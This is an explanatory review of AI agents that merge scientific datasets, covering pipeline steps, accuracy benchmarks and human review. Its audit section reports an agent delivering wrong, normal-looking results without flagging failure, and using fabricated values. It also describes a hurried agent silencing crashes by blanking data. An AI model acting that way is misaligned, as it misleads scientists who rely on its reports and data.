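# AI agents for scientific data integration: reliability, expert validation and silent errors

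## What is scientific data integration, and what do AI agents do in it?

Scientific data integration means combining datasets from different sources into one consistent dataset. The sources may be laboratories, hospitals, instruments, public repositories or tables in published papers. Researchers do this because single studies are small, and because machine-learning models in chemistry, biology and medicine usually need more data than any one laboratory can produce.

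People have integrated scientific data with spreadsheets and custom scripts for decades, and many still do. AI agents now do a growing share of this work. An agent here is a language model that plans steps, calls tools and often writes and runs code to finish a task. It usually produces a transformation pipeline, which is the ordered series of steps, mostly code, that turns the source files into the integrated dataset. It is easier to show that agents save time than to show that the merged numbers are right, because wrong numbers in a table look the same as correct ones.

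### Why datasets on the same question rarely fit together

In *Interactive Data Harmonization with LLM Agents*, Santos and Lopez (2025) describe two studies of endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb. The studies produced tables of clinical data on 153 and 190 patient samples. Although the same research consortium ran both studies, one table has 179 columns and the other 213, with different names and codes. For example, one table records tumour grade as "FIGO grade 1" where the other has "G1 Well differentiated". A pathologist can tell that these mean the same thing, but a program that compares text would treat them as different.

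Some mismatches can't be resolved from the files alone. A cell containing "NA" could mean that nobody recorded the value, or that somebody tried to find it out and couldn't. The standard vocabulary for cancer data has separate codes for "Not Reported" and "Unknown", and the right choice depends on how the hospital collected its data.

Tables also drop context. *Self-Driving Datasets* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of oral bioavailability, the share of a swallowed drug that reaches the bloodstream, which may depend on whether the patient had eaten. A database that records bioavailability but not meals mixes measurements taken with and without food, and its users can't tell them apart. Data in published papers can be hard even to find. *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence is scattered across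 long text, dense tables and figures, so one record often has to combine several fragments. For example, a measurement may be in a table, its unit in the caption and the species in the methods section.

Careful human work doesn't give an error-free baseline either. Curation means selecting, correcting and labelling data so that others can use them. *Advancing FAIR data management through AI-assisted curation of morphological data matrices* (Berardini, 2026) lists typing errors, inconsistent formatting and missing descriptions among the usual faults of manual curation.

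### The steps from source files to one table

Suppose two laboratories have tested the same compound against the same enzyme. Both report an IC50, the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity, so a lower IC50 means a more potent compound. Lab A reports 50 nM (nanomolar) and Lab B reports 0.05 µM (micromolar). These results are equal, because one micromolar is 1,000 nanomolar. Recording them as equal values in one table takes six steps, which real projects often interleave or repeat.

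The first step is to extract metadata, the data that describe a measurement, such as the tissue, species, unit or instrument. Lab A puts the unit in its column name, "IC50_nM". Lab B calls its column "potency" and gives the unit only in a note under the table, so the pipeline has to find that note and attach "µM" to lab B's numbers. Agents already extract metadata on a large scale, for instance in scBaseCount, a collection of single-cell gene-activity data from public archives.

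Schema matching is the task of finding which columns in different tables mean the same thing, in this case "IC50_nM" and "potency". The two names share no word, so comparing their spelling fails. Language models have their clearest advantage over older software here. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* that similarity-based matching struggles with abbreviations, synonyms and specialist terms, which a language model can often resolve from what it learned in training.

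Once the columns correspond, value normalization converts units, codes, dates and names to one standard form. "7th April 2021" becomes "20210407", and lab B's 0.05 becomes 50. Chemists often go a step further and store potency on a logarithmic scale, as the pIC50:

pIC50 = −log₁₀(IC50 in moles per litre)

An IC50 of 50 nM (50 × 10⁻⁹ moles per litre) corresponds to a pIC50 of 7.3. Each additional unit of pIC50 means the compound is ten times more potent.

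Ontology mapping matches a free-text description to a term in an ontology, which is a controlled scientific vocabulary. If lab A ran its test in "HEK293" cells and lab B in "human embryonic kidney cells", lab B's phrase might refer to the same cell line, a variant of it, or cells fresh from tissue, so a person or a program has to choose a term. In *schema-miner pro*, a system for describing scientific processes in a structured form, an agent makes such choices using the wording and meaning of the terms and feedback from experts.

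Entity matching then determines which records describe the same thing, such as a sample, person or compound. Drugs can be hard to match because their names can change during development. For example, the cancer drug imatinib appears in older papers as STI-571. Drugs can also come as salts, and whether imatinib and its salt imatinib mesylate count as one compound depends on what the dataset is for.

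Data fusion, the last step, produces a single value when matched records disagree. Labs A and B agree, so there is no conflict to resolve. If lab B had measured 80 nM, the pipeline would need a rule, such as taking the average or using the value from the lab with the better assay.

### Errors that stop a pipeline and errors that do not

If the pipeline misses the note under lab B's table and reads 0.05 as nanomolar, the compound's IC50 becomes 0.05 nM and its pIC50 becomes 10.3 instead of 7.3. The compound then looks a thousand times more potent than it is. The pipeline doesn't crash, and the value is a positive number in the right column. A simple upper limit might not catch the error, because a few real compounds are that potent. If the fusion rule averages the two laboratories' pIC50 values, the final table shows 8.8, which neither laboratory measured.

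This is a silent error, a wrong result that looks normal and comes with no failure message or warning. A loud error stops the program or produces a message. The same misunderstanding could have caused a loud error if lab B had typed "0.05 µM" into the cell itself, because a script written to read numbers would have stopped at the letters and someone would have looked. But a programmer or an agent in a hurry might then get rid of the crash by using a common setting in data-handling software that replaces anything that is not a number with a blank. Lab B's result would then disappear from the dataset without a warning.

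Omissions of this kind also occur outside science. *Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from business analysis, in which an analyst asks an AI system for the main complaints about a company's products and gets back a polished paragraph. The analyst cannot tell from the paragraph whether the system's filter for "complaints" left out important data sources. A scientist who receives a finished table has the same problem.

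The damage a silent error does depends largely on whether it is random or systematic. Random errors affect records by chance, as when a curator mistypes one value in two hundred. Systematic errors repeat in every record that shares some feature. The unit mistake is systematic because it raises every one of lab B's compounds by exactly three pIC50 units. Averaging over many records partly cancels random errors, but a systematic shift stays the same size however many records lab B sends. The shift also leaves the ranking of lab B's compounds and the differences between them unchanged, so a plot of lab B's results alone would look normal.

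Researchers usually score the matching steps with three figures, and a small count shows what these measure. Say that two tables have 20 pairs of columns that truly correspond, and that an agent proposes 16 pairs, of which 12 are right. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are right, 12 out of 16, or 75%. Recall is the share of true matches that the agent found, 12 out of 20, or 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

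F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so an agent cannot get a good score by proposing only the one or two pairs it is sure of. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, the F1 score is 18%. But the score counts all matches equally, so a wrong match for the potency column lowers it as much as a wrong match for an unused comments column.

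### Three ways of using agents

In the simplest setup, an agent gets the files, a description of the dataset the scientist wants, and a place to run code. It writes a script, runs it, reads the output or error message, and revises the script until it finishes. Zhou and colleagues see recent work moving toward generated programs, among other hybrids, because putting every record through a large model costs too much. A script can also be read and rerun by anyone. But a wrong line affects every row it processes, so errors in generated code tend to be systematic.

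Another approach involves a scientist while the pipeline is being built. Santos and Lopez built a prototype called Harmonia, whose language model uses established routines from a software library for most of the matching, reviews the results, and prompts the user when a decision requires outside knowledge. (Other designs let the agent make proposals but not execute them.) In the 2025 demonstration, the user loads one of the endometrial cancer tables, keeps eleven columns, and asks Harmonia to match them to the vocabulary of the Genomic Data Commons, a standard for describing cancer data.

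The matching routine paired the column for the tumour's tissue type with a field called "roots". The agent caught this error and suggested "primary_diagnosis" instead, and the user agreed. But the agent missed that the routine had also paired tumour size with a field for tumour depth. The user, who knew the standard, asked for alternatives, and the agent then found the field for the largest diameter. When they came to the values, a fast string-matching routine had mapped all three FIGO grades to "Low Grade", though grade 3 is the most aggressive, and stage II to "Stage III". The agent corrected all of these value errors without help.

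Two other pairings, "Country" with "country_of_birth" and "Age" with "age_at_onset", went through without comment from either side because the names fit so well. Santos and Lopez treat both as correct, and they may well be. But "Country" could just as easily record where the patient was treated, and "Age" could be the patient's age at surgery rather than when the disease began.

At the end, the agent writes the agreed mappings into a specification file, and ordinary software can rebuild the harmonized table from that file without calling the language model again. The conversation is less repeatable. Santos and Lopez found that the model usually caught wrong mappings but occasionally missed them, even when given the same prompts. They present one worked case and no error rates, so Harmonia shows how a scientist and an agent can divide the work, but not how often this succeeds.

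A larger design splits the task among several agents. *SciDataCopilot* (Rao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses four, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the language model. The first scans the source files and describes their contents, the second turns the scientist's request into a plan, the third writes and runs the processing code, and the fourth merges the outputs. Before any code runs, a reviewing agent checks the plan against the request for drift from the question, missing variables, and faulty logic, such as merging data with mismatched time scales.

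In one test, a one-sentence request for all enzyme catalysis data produced 214,104 reaction records on 168,576 enzymes. The run took about five hours and, according to Rao and colleagues, needed "only minimal human inspection for final result validation". The new dataset is almost twenty times as large as the specialist database they compare it with, which has 10,957 reactions. This comparison somewhat overstates the system's achievement, because the specialist database covers only one enzyme family, the cytochromes P450, and still holds more reactions for that family than the new dataset does. All the new records also came from one source, the protein database UniProt, so the case tests retrieval and structuring much more than merging. Rao and colleagues report counts and hours for this case, but not how many of the records are wrong.

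SciDataCopilot has a repair loop. When a program fails, the agent reads the error trace and rewrites the code, and if repeated attempts fail, it reports what went wrong. Lab B's 0.05 would not trigger this loop because it would cause neither a warning nor a crash. The reviewing agent might in principle catch such a mistake, but only if the unit appeared in the plan it reviewed.

### Who uses such tools now, and what approval they require

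In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues wrote that few agent systems for data preparation had been "fully studied and implemented in practice". Several organizations have since released tools for scientists. These tools differ in how much they support human-in-the-loop validation, in which a person must inspect or approve an agent's work at set points. This person, the expert reviewer, is a domain scientist or a curator.

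*Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's Dataset Curator on 1 December 2026. The tool works inside Antigravity, Google's software for running agents, and extracts measurements from the tables and spreadsheet supplements of papers. *Google Antigravity Adds Citation Checks and Data Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports the company's claim that the tool cuts weeks of this work to hours. Scientists take part in the first of its three steps, schema alignment, and can trace extracted measurements back to their sources. A record of where each value came from and what was done to it is called provenance. In the two-laboratory example, a reader who doubted the pIC50 of 10.3 could use provenance to trace it back to the note under lab B's table.

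The Synapse Agent fills in metadata labels for files on Synapse, a platform that holds more than three petabytes of biomedical data and is run by Sage Bionetworks, a nonprofit research organization. Researchers have to label every file they upload there, sometimes hundreds of them. *Leveraging AI Agents for Efficient Data Annotation*, by Moon, Vu and colleagues, describes how the agent produces the labels from file names, project pages and the rules of the data model. The user can guide it in conversation. The paper calls the application a proof of concept and specifies no point at which a person must approve the labels.

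Smaller projects follow a similar pattern. Many files in MorphoBank, a repository for data on the anatomy of living and extinct species, contain only a grid of codes. *How an intern used LLMs to recover missing information* (Morton, 2026) explains how the repository's proof-of-concept tool, MatrixCurator, finds descriptions of the anatomical features in the published papers and adds them to the grid. *Can AI help discover new food physics?* (Mulhollem, 2026) reports that a Penn State team used several agents under expert guidance to build a database of food properties from the literature.

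"Guidance" can mean almost anything, but BERIL, a set of agent skills for the biology platform KBase, has a strict approval rule. Its agent may start an analysis only if the project file records an approval with a fingerprint computed from the text of the current plan. If anyone edits the plan after the approval, the fingerprints no longer match and the approval lapses. The rule covers only analyses, but it could also be applied to data integration.

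Repositories, which are responsible for the data they publish, are more cautious than toolmakers. Several of them met in London on 7 October 2026 at a session of the Research Data Alliance, an international body for data sharing. The speakers came from the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, the Archaeology Data Service, the German chemistry network NFDI4Chem and KU Leuven, among others. *Harnessing automation and AI tools to advance data curation* (Macneil, 2026) reports their conclusion that automated rule-based checks are often sufficient and are easier to put in place than AI. Some AI applications are already running and others are being tested, but the participants considered human expertise and oversight still essential. They thought "AI-supported human curation" might be a more accurate name for their work.

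These are the judgements of experienced curators, not measurements, and curators have an obvious stake in their work being seen as necessary. Their point about rules is still easy to believe. A rule that rejects any potency column without a stated unit takes a few lines of code, gives the same result every time, and would have rejected lab B's table. But it works only where a standard requires the unit. The session's participants concluded that automation and AI both depend on clearly defined standards and on data that somebody has already curated well.

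## How accurate are agents at each step of integration?

Language models now match ordinary table columns about as well as people do, at least when the tables are public and fairly simple. They are less reliable at choosing between conflicting values and at picking terms from large scientific vocabularies. Published scores can also overstate their accuracy, because many tests use vocabularies that were probably in the models' training data.

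### Four steps with one model, on games, companies and music

The test that covers the most steps with a single model uses business and entertainment data, not scientific data. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (Steiner and Bizer, March 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 configured pipelines for three cases: video games, large companies and music releases. Each case had three public tables to merge, with 5 to 10 columns and between about 1,900 and 46,600 rows. For comparison, graduate students on a data integration course built pipelines for the same tables with the same software library. GPT-5.2 wasn't quite an agent in this test, because Steiner and Bizer fixed the order of the steps in advance. The model supplied what a person normally would at each step, such as column matches and training labels.

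In schema matching, GPT-5.2 found all 67 column correspondences. Two of the nine tables had headers like "Attribute_1", so the model had to use the values instead, and it distinguished company assets from revenue by the size of the numbers. Older software that compares column names reached an average F1 of only 0.32. But the students also found all 67 by looking at names and sample values, so the task was too easy to show the model's limits.

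For value normalization, Steiner and Bizer's pipeline used GPT-5.2 to map categories such as platform, genre and industry to standard lists. The mappings covered 114,420 of 124,221 values (92%). Steiner and Bizer inspected the mappings by hand and found them sensible, but they don't report how many values were converted correctly. When a standard list has no suitable entry, the pipeline keeps the original wording and passes it on to the matching and fusion steps. A later step may then treat two spellings of one genre as a real disagreement.

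Ordinary code handled the dates, numbers and units, and converted 96% of them, but it did not check whether the values were plausible. It treated an album duration of "2000" as 2,000 minutes, when the figure was probably in seconds (about 33 minutes). This is the same kind of silent error as lab B's 0.05 in the two-laboratory example.

The model seems to match entities better than people do. GPT-5.2 labelled a few hundred to a few thousand pairs of records per comparison as "same" or "different", and a smaller conventional model learned from those labels. The labelling cost about $5 in total, while using GPT-5.2 to compare every pair would have cost about $466. Matchers trained this way reached an average F1 of 0.937 on test pairs that people had labelled. The same matchers reached 0.916 when trained on the students' labels instead, and the students' own hand-configured matchers reached 0.894.

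The lead over the students' labels comes from a single comparison, between two of the games tables, where the model's labels gave 0.979 and the students' gave 0.839. Steiner and Bizer suggest the students may have mislabelled some pairs there, or the model's procedure may have picked more useful examples. Across the other five comparisons, the students' labels were slightly ahead, at 0.931 to 0.929. GPT-5.2's labels were therefore about as good as the students', at a small fraction of the cost.

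GPT-5.2 did worst at data fusion. The pipeline chooses a rule for each column, such as taking the median, by testing candidate rules against a small set of reference answers. The fused values were right 81.6% of the time when students had looked up those answers, 76.1% when GPT-5.2 supplied them from memory, and 77.3% when it could search the web. Nearly all of the gap came from the companies case, where the model gave a firm's present headquarters or revenue but the tables recorded earlier ones. The test sets held only 15 to 23 merged records per case, so differences of a few points could be chance. The same problem could arise in science, where taxonomists reclassify species and biologists rename genes. A model relying on current knowledge may then wrongly change an old record that was right for its time.

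Each case cost roughly $10 and took about two hours of computing, compared with an estimated 19 or more hours of student work. These savings would matter even if the pipeline were only as accurate as the students. It is less clear how far the accuracy carries over to science. The pipeline assumes flat tables in which each column corresponds to exactly one other, and professional data engineers might have done better than the students. Steiner and Bizer also acknowledge that all the data are public, so GPT-5.2 may have memorized some of the answers.

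### Columns and survey questions in health research

Researchers combine health studies that word their questions differently by mapping the questions to common data elements, which are standard variables with fixed definitions.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Semiautomated Data Harmonization Pipeline* (Kim, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on this task. The paper came out in October 2026, but the model dates from May 2024, so its scores don't show how well current models perform. The model had to match 884 survey items, from eight projects in a US research consortium on chronic disease, to 114 groups of common data elements. Without human review, an average of 86.7% of the matched item pairs were correct. This rose to 95.9% when researchers reviewed and corrected the matches. Scoring by group is more lenient because only the key concepts have to match, and it gave 94.9%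 without review and 98.9% with it.

GPT-4o missed valid matches more often than it proposed wrong ones. These omissions are also silent errors, because it looks as if the project never included the question.

One reason to read these averages with care is that the reference answers weren't fully independent of the technology under test. For most projects, GPT-4-turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, generated suggested answers, the project teams corrected them, and the consortium settled the final versions by consensus. If everyone overlooked a mistake by GPT-4-turbo, it stayed in the reference answers.

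The other problem is that the score excludes every match Kim and colleagues classed as incomplete, meaning that a project's question overlapped only partly with the standard one. For example, the standard item covers a current diagnosis of heart disease, while one project asked about current and past heart attacks. Whether to combine such answers depends on the research question, so there's a fair case for not marking the model right or wrong on them. But a scientist who needs one merged table still has to decide whether to combine them. Counting all the incomplete matches as unresolved lowers the averages to about 90% with review and 83% without. Kim and colleagues don't report these averages, which are a rough recalculation from their figures for each project. The effect varies widely, since three projects had no incomplete matches, while in another they made up 17% of the matches after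 review.

In *A new AI assisted approach aligns data standards and accelerates interoperability* (June 2026), Long, Ballard and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to write common data elements. The model produced titles, descriptions, permitted values and other fields for about 42,000 variables from 31 sources. Experts then checked the fields and left 94% of them unchanged, though a high average can come from a large number of easy cases.

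About 85% of those variables came from established coding systems such as the International Classification of Diseases, which supplies a clear title for every code. For diagnosis codes, Long and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4 for the permitted values, because yes or no was enough. When they left out the coding systems and gave each remaining source equal weight, the share needing no revision fell to 83.8%. Among these messier sources, it ranged from 100% for a nutrition database to 33% for a clinic's intake form. The database entries mentioned nutrients, units and times of collection, while the intake form used codes like "A1" and "Gtxt" that most people couldn't interpret either.

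Long and colleagues also tested how well the finished library covered studies that weren't used to build it. They took column headers from two large research programmes, on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and looked for matching elements. The abstract says 32.4% of headers were matched, but the results section says 25.8%, and pooling the paper's figures for the four tables (634 headers) gives about 26%. By any of these figures, most headers had no confirmed match. GPT-4 doesn't account for all of the unmatched headers, because a text search engine did the matching and a header can't match an element that doesn't exist yet. Still, the 26% is a better guide than the 94% to what a user with a new dataset would experience.

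Better documentation helps, but even clearly described variables can be hard to match. *A benchmark of text embedding models for semantic harmonization* (Adams, Salimi and colleagues, December 2025) tested five embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. The models had to match variables from seven Alzheimer's datasets to a standard list of about 1,300. Two of the datasets had descriptions that curators had graded "excellent", such as "CSF Aβ42 concentration", which names both the substance and the fluid. Even on these two, the best models ranked the right variable first only 58% and 39% of the time. An agent should do better, because embedding models only pick the nearest text and can't reason about it. But many agent systems use embedding models to draw up the shortlist from which the language model chooses.

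### Choosing terms from a scientific vocabulary

The largest of these tests of ontology mapping shows the danger of a bad shortlist. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues, July 2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human curators in Gemma, a database of gene-activity experiments. GPT-4o received each experiment's public description and, where available, parts of the published paper. It had to identify which mouse strains or cell lines the scientists had used, not just mentioned, and pick the right ontology terms.

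GPT-4o got every strain right in 77% of 6,013 experiments, and every cell line right in 59% of 3,377. The size of the vocabulary probably explains much of the difference. The list of 156 strain terms fitted into the prompt, but the list of 46,032 cell line terms didn't, so Rogic and colleagues split the task. GPT-4o first named the cell line in its own words, then an embedding search returned the 50 closest terms, and GPT-4o chose among them. In one experiment it correctly identified "BJ cells", but the search ranked the right term 87th, so it wasn't on the shortlist. GPT-4o instead chose "BJ-derived cell line", which looks reasonable because it is a valid term in the right field.

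GPT-4o also tended to add detail that the source didn't support. In one case the text mentioned only the mouse strain FVB, and the model returned FVB/NJ, a specific substrain. Rogic and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to prefer the most general strain consistent with the evidence. Such errors then became less common but didn't disappear.

These results may not be outdated. Rogic and colleagues also ran newer models on samples of 500 experiments, and found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One reason may be that the newer models got the same prompts and, for cell lines, the same kind of shortlist, since even a stronger model can't choose a term that isn't on the list.

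The human labels also had errors. When the curators checked the cases where GPT-4o and Gemma disagreed, they corrected Gemma's labels for 247 experiments, often because the public record and the paper named slightly different strains. They didn't check cases where the two agreed, so any mistake that both made would still count as correct.

Agents that can search a vocabulary themselves seem to do better. In *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes*, Balhoff and Lapp (2026) had five models turn descriptions of anatomy, such as a backward-curving tooth crown, into combinations of ontology terms, a task that usually takes a trained curator. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent read the original paper and the guide that human curators had used, searched four ontologies,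 and wrote its annotations. It then ran a script that flagged invented identifiers and mismatched labels, and revised its work until the script flagged nothing.

All five agents scored within the range of three trained human curators on nearly every measure when tested on 344 descriptions. The three Claude models beat two of the curators on most measures, but the most experienced curator was clearly ahead overall. At July 2026 prices, the two Opus models cost between $0.26 and $0.43 per anatomical feature, compared with Balhoff and Lapp's estimate of at least $7.41 for a human curator.

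This is the strongest evidence here that agents can do a skilled scientific curation task, but "within the human range" is a looser standard than it sounds. The scoring gives partial credit for related terms, so it doesn't show what share of the annotations were exactly right. The human range is also wide and uncertain because it comes from only three people. The agents never had to deal with a missing term, because the ontologies already included terms that the original curators had requested while working on the same descriptions.

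The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Balhoff and Lapp tried two smaller open-weight models on a laptop, and neither completed the task. These models invented identifiers, gave up on the checking script, or stopped before finishing a paper. Even the best models in the test are no longer new, and Balhoff and Lapp used newer ones, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to help draft their paper.

### How much of a high score is memory?

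The reference annotations in that study have been public since 2018, so the agents may have seen some of them in training. This problem, called benchmark contamination, can raise a model's score. *MetaHarmonizer* (Li, Dhal and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a way to measure it for schema matching and tested five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

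1. Each model matches 165 column names from ten cancer studies to the 736 fields of the Genomic Data Commons, the vocabulary that Santos and Lopez used in their demonstration of Harmonia. The models' first choice was right 83.0% to 89.7% of the time. All five were right on the same 131 columns, which made Li and colleagues suspect a shared source.
2. The researchers reword the column names of the studies, using synonyms or different abbreviations. The models coped with this better than Li and colleagues' own matching software did, which suggests some real skill with language.
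3. They go back to the original column names and instead rename all 736 target fields, giving each a new name with the same meaning. Accuracy fell by 12.1 to 23.6 percentage points, which leaves the models somewhere between about 59% and 78%.
4. They ask the models for Genomic Data Commons identifiers without showing them the list of fields. Three of the five models recovered 80% to 100% of the identifiers.

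Results from SchemaMapper, the researchers' own software, provide some evidence that the new names in the third step weren't just harder to match. SchemaMapper uses a language model once, to list alternative names for each field, and then does the matching with conventional methods. Its accuracy changed by no more than three points after the renaming. It had trailed the language models by 10 points or more, and now led all five by 2.4 to 7.3 points. Li and colleagues have an interest in this result, but the fourth step, which doesn't involve their software, supports the same conclusion.

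The scores above 80% are the fairer guide if the job is to convert data to the Genomic Data Commons standard, since a model can legitimately use what it remembers of that standard. The lower scores matter to a laboratory that wants to map data to its own internal format, which no model has seen. Neither Steiner and Bizer nor Balhoff and Lapp ran a control like this, so their results could drop by a similar amount on private data, or by much less. Balhoff and Lapp point out that they could watch the agents look up terms and compare definitions, which is some evidence that the agents weren't relying on memory alone.

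Recall helps much less with ontology mapping, where the vocabularies are larger and the descriptions more informal. Li and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models they tested, 888 health descriptions from UK Biobank, such as "blood clot in the lung" for pulmonary embolism. Working from memory, it chose the right term 54.9% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 34.5%, where a hallucination is a plausible term that the vocabulary doesn't contain. With all 17,638 valid terms in the prompt, accuracy rose to 63.7% and the hallucination rate fell to 6.0%. Checking answers against the vocabulary would catch the remaining hallucinations, but not the much larger number of real terms that were wrong. The team's specialized search software, which can return only real terms, reached 83.0% accuracy.

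### Common terms and rare ones

Most of these averages mix familiar cases with unfamiliar ones, and accuracy can differ greatly between the two. *Metadata harmonization from biological datasets with language models* (Verbitsky, Boutet and Eslami, October 2025) reports the widest gap. Its main models were versions of GPT-2, a small and now very old model, trained to turn researchers' informal cancer terms into standard ones. When the standard term had appeared in training and only the informal wording was new, the best version had the right answer among its top five suggestions 96% of the time. For standard terms that were new to it and of a kind it hadn't met before, the figure was 17%. GPT-4o, with no special training, averaged about 25% across all the tests.

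GPT-2 is obsolete for this task, but later models show smaller gaps of the same kind. In the chronic-disease consortium, GPT-4o without review matched 97.4% of item pairs correctly in a project whose questions largely followed the standard ones, but only 69.8% in another. The second project was one of three in which GPT-4o often missed questions on depression, stress or loneliness, because they came from different questionnaires than the standard items. Kim and colleagues found that human review raised this project's score to 100% but did not change the score in a different project.

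An agent's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on rare categories. Suppose a dataset has 900 samples from common cell lines, which an agent labels with 98% accuracy, and 100 from rare ones, which it labels with 40% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 92.2%, but 60 of the 78 errors fall on the rare lines. These errors are also likely to be systematic, because an agent that confuses a rare line with a common one will tend to do so every time. Most of the samples in a study of the rare lines would be mislabelled, which a researcher studying the common lines might never notice.

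## How often do complete agent-built pipelines go wrong without warning?

In an audit from September 2026, about 42% of the results a data-analysis agent delivered were wrong and came without a warning. The agent ran on a small, cheap model and most of its tasks weren't scientific, so the figure is a poor estimate for a laboratory that uses a stronger model. But agents also often fail at longer analyses in tests on scientific data, and most of these failures look like finished work.

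### How small error rates add up

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps and an agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so nearly one pipeline in five contains an error. At 95% per step, only about 60% of pipelines are free of errors.

Real errors aren't independent, which mostly raises the share of pipelines with no errors. With a 2% error rate at each of ten steps, 100 pipelines would contain about 20 errors. The number of error-free pipelines could range from 80, if every error falls in a different pipeline, to 98, if the errors are all concentrated in two. The 82 that would be expected if errors were independent is close to the worst case.

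Errors tend to cluster in the same pipelines, because a badly documented dataset causes trouble at every step and one misunderstanding can spoil several steps. In the two-laboratory example, an agent that misses the note about micromolar units gets the metadata, the conversion and the fused value wrong. More than 82 of the 100 pipelines would therefore probably be clean, but each flawed one would contain several related errors.

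The assumption that every step is right 98% of the time is harder to defend than the assumption that errors are independent. Researchers often measure a step's accuracy by giving the agent correct inputs, but in a complete pipeline the agent works from its own earlier output, which may contain errors. Steps also differ in difficulty, and a pipeline can't be right more often than its least accurate step. If nine steps are right 98% of the time and the tenth 80%, at most 80% of pipelines are free of errors, even if the errors tend to occur in the same pipelines.

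A mistake can also be hard to trace from its effects. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), which covers data-science agents in general, describes failure signals as "sparse and non-local". For example, an odd value in the final table may come from a column the agent matched wrongly at the start.

### An audit of failed runs

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when DS-STAR, a data analysis agent, gets a task wrong. DS-STAR reads the source files, writes a plan and code, and repeatedly checks its plan against the results. Yan and colleagues ran it on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. KramaBench uses raw files from mostly scientific fields, DA-Code covers general data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis, and DABStep uses financial data.

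DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. On 405 of them (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no failure. It delivered nothing on 84 tasks, so silent errors were almost five times as common as missing results.

Silent errors made up 69.8% of the runs that scored zero and 41.8% of all delivered results (405 of about 970). The second figure is the relevant one for someone who has just received a result. The true rate may be higher, because Yan and colleagues audited only the runs that scored zero and would have missed any silent errors in partly correct answers.

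They sorted the silent errors into five categories and gave each error one main category:

- **Wrong scope or selection:** the agent analyses the wrong part of the data. This affected 17.6% of delivered results, more than any other category.
- **Wrong transformation:** the agent reshapes or combines data incorrectly. This affected 12.4%.
- **Wrong calculation:** the agent computes the wrong quantity.
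- **Wrong output:** the result doesn't have the content or form that the task asked for.
- **Fabricated or unsupported data:** the agent uses values that the sources don't support.

The last three categories together affected about 12% of delivered results. More than two-thirds of the silent errors were therefore in choosing or transforming data, the two tasks that make up most of data integration.

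In one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. The correct table has five rows, with first place next to first place and so on. The agent merged the two lists without specifying how to match their rows, so the software paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other. This produced a tidy table of 25 rows, most of them meaningless. The code was valid, so the software gave no error message.

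In another task, the agent lost a whole year of data. It had combined tables with an inner join, which keeps only the rows with a match in both tables, and that year had no match. Scientists routinely use inner joins to merge datasets, and a missing year is much harder to notice than 20 extra rows.

The 41.8% may not apply directly to scientific work. It comes from a cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with which DS-STAR's whole KramaBench run cost $3.47. Only 104 of the 1,054 tasks came from KramaBench, and some of those were legal tasks. Yan and colleagues also classified the errors themselves, and they have an interest in the result because they built RADAR, a competing system designed to reduce silent errors. Still, a better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When they switched DS-STAR to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, its KramaBench score rose only from 0.484 to 0.530.

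### Whole tasks on raw scientific files

KramaBench is the part of this evidence closest to scientific data integration. In each of its 104 tasks, an agent is given a question and has to find the relevant files in a large collection of raw files, clean and combine them, and calculate an answer. Human experts also attempted the tasks as part of the KramaBench study. The table compares them with DA-Agent, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning, running code and reading the result. With GPT-5.6 Luna, DA-Agent was the best of the six existing agents that Yan and colleagues tested.

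| Domain | Human experts | DA-Agent with GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Archaeology | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Astronomy | 0.700 | 0.417 |
| Biomedical | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| Environment | 0.769 | 0.683 |
| Legal | 0.867 | 0.667 |
| Wildfire | 0.662 | 0.703 |
| **Overall** | **0.768** | **0.610** |

The experts did better overall, but they lost almost a quarter of the available marks, and the agent slightly outscored them on wildfire data. The gap also depends heavily on the software around the model. RADAR scored 0.738 with the same model, close to the experts' score. The large biomedical gap comes from only nine tasks, so each one is worth 11 points.

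When Yan and colleagues gave DS-STAR the correct files, its score with the DeepSeek model rose from 0.484 to 0.580. Most of the points it lost therefore came from how it handled the data rather than from failing to find the right files.

### Single-cell analysis

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in each of thousands of cells. *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns routine analyses of such data into 394 problems. Each problem gives the agent the data as they stood just before one step of the analysis, and a program marks the answer as right or wrong. The researchers ran several valid methods and set the range of accepted answers to allow for legitimate differences between them.

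In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 52.8% of problems right, the highest score among eight models. Claude Opus 4.5 got 49.9%, GPT-5.2 got 45.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 29.2%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so current agents would probably score higher.

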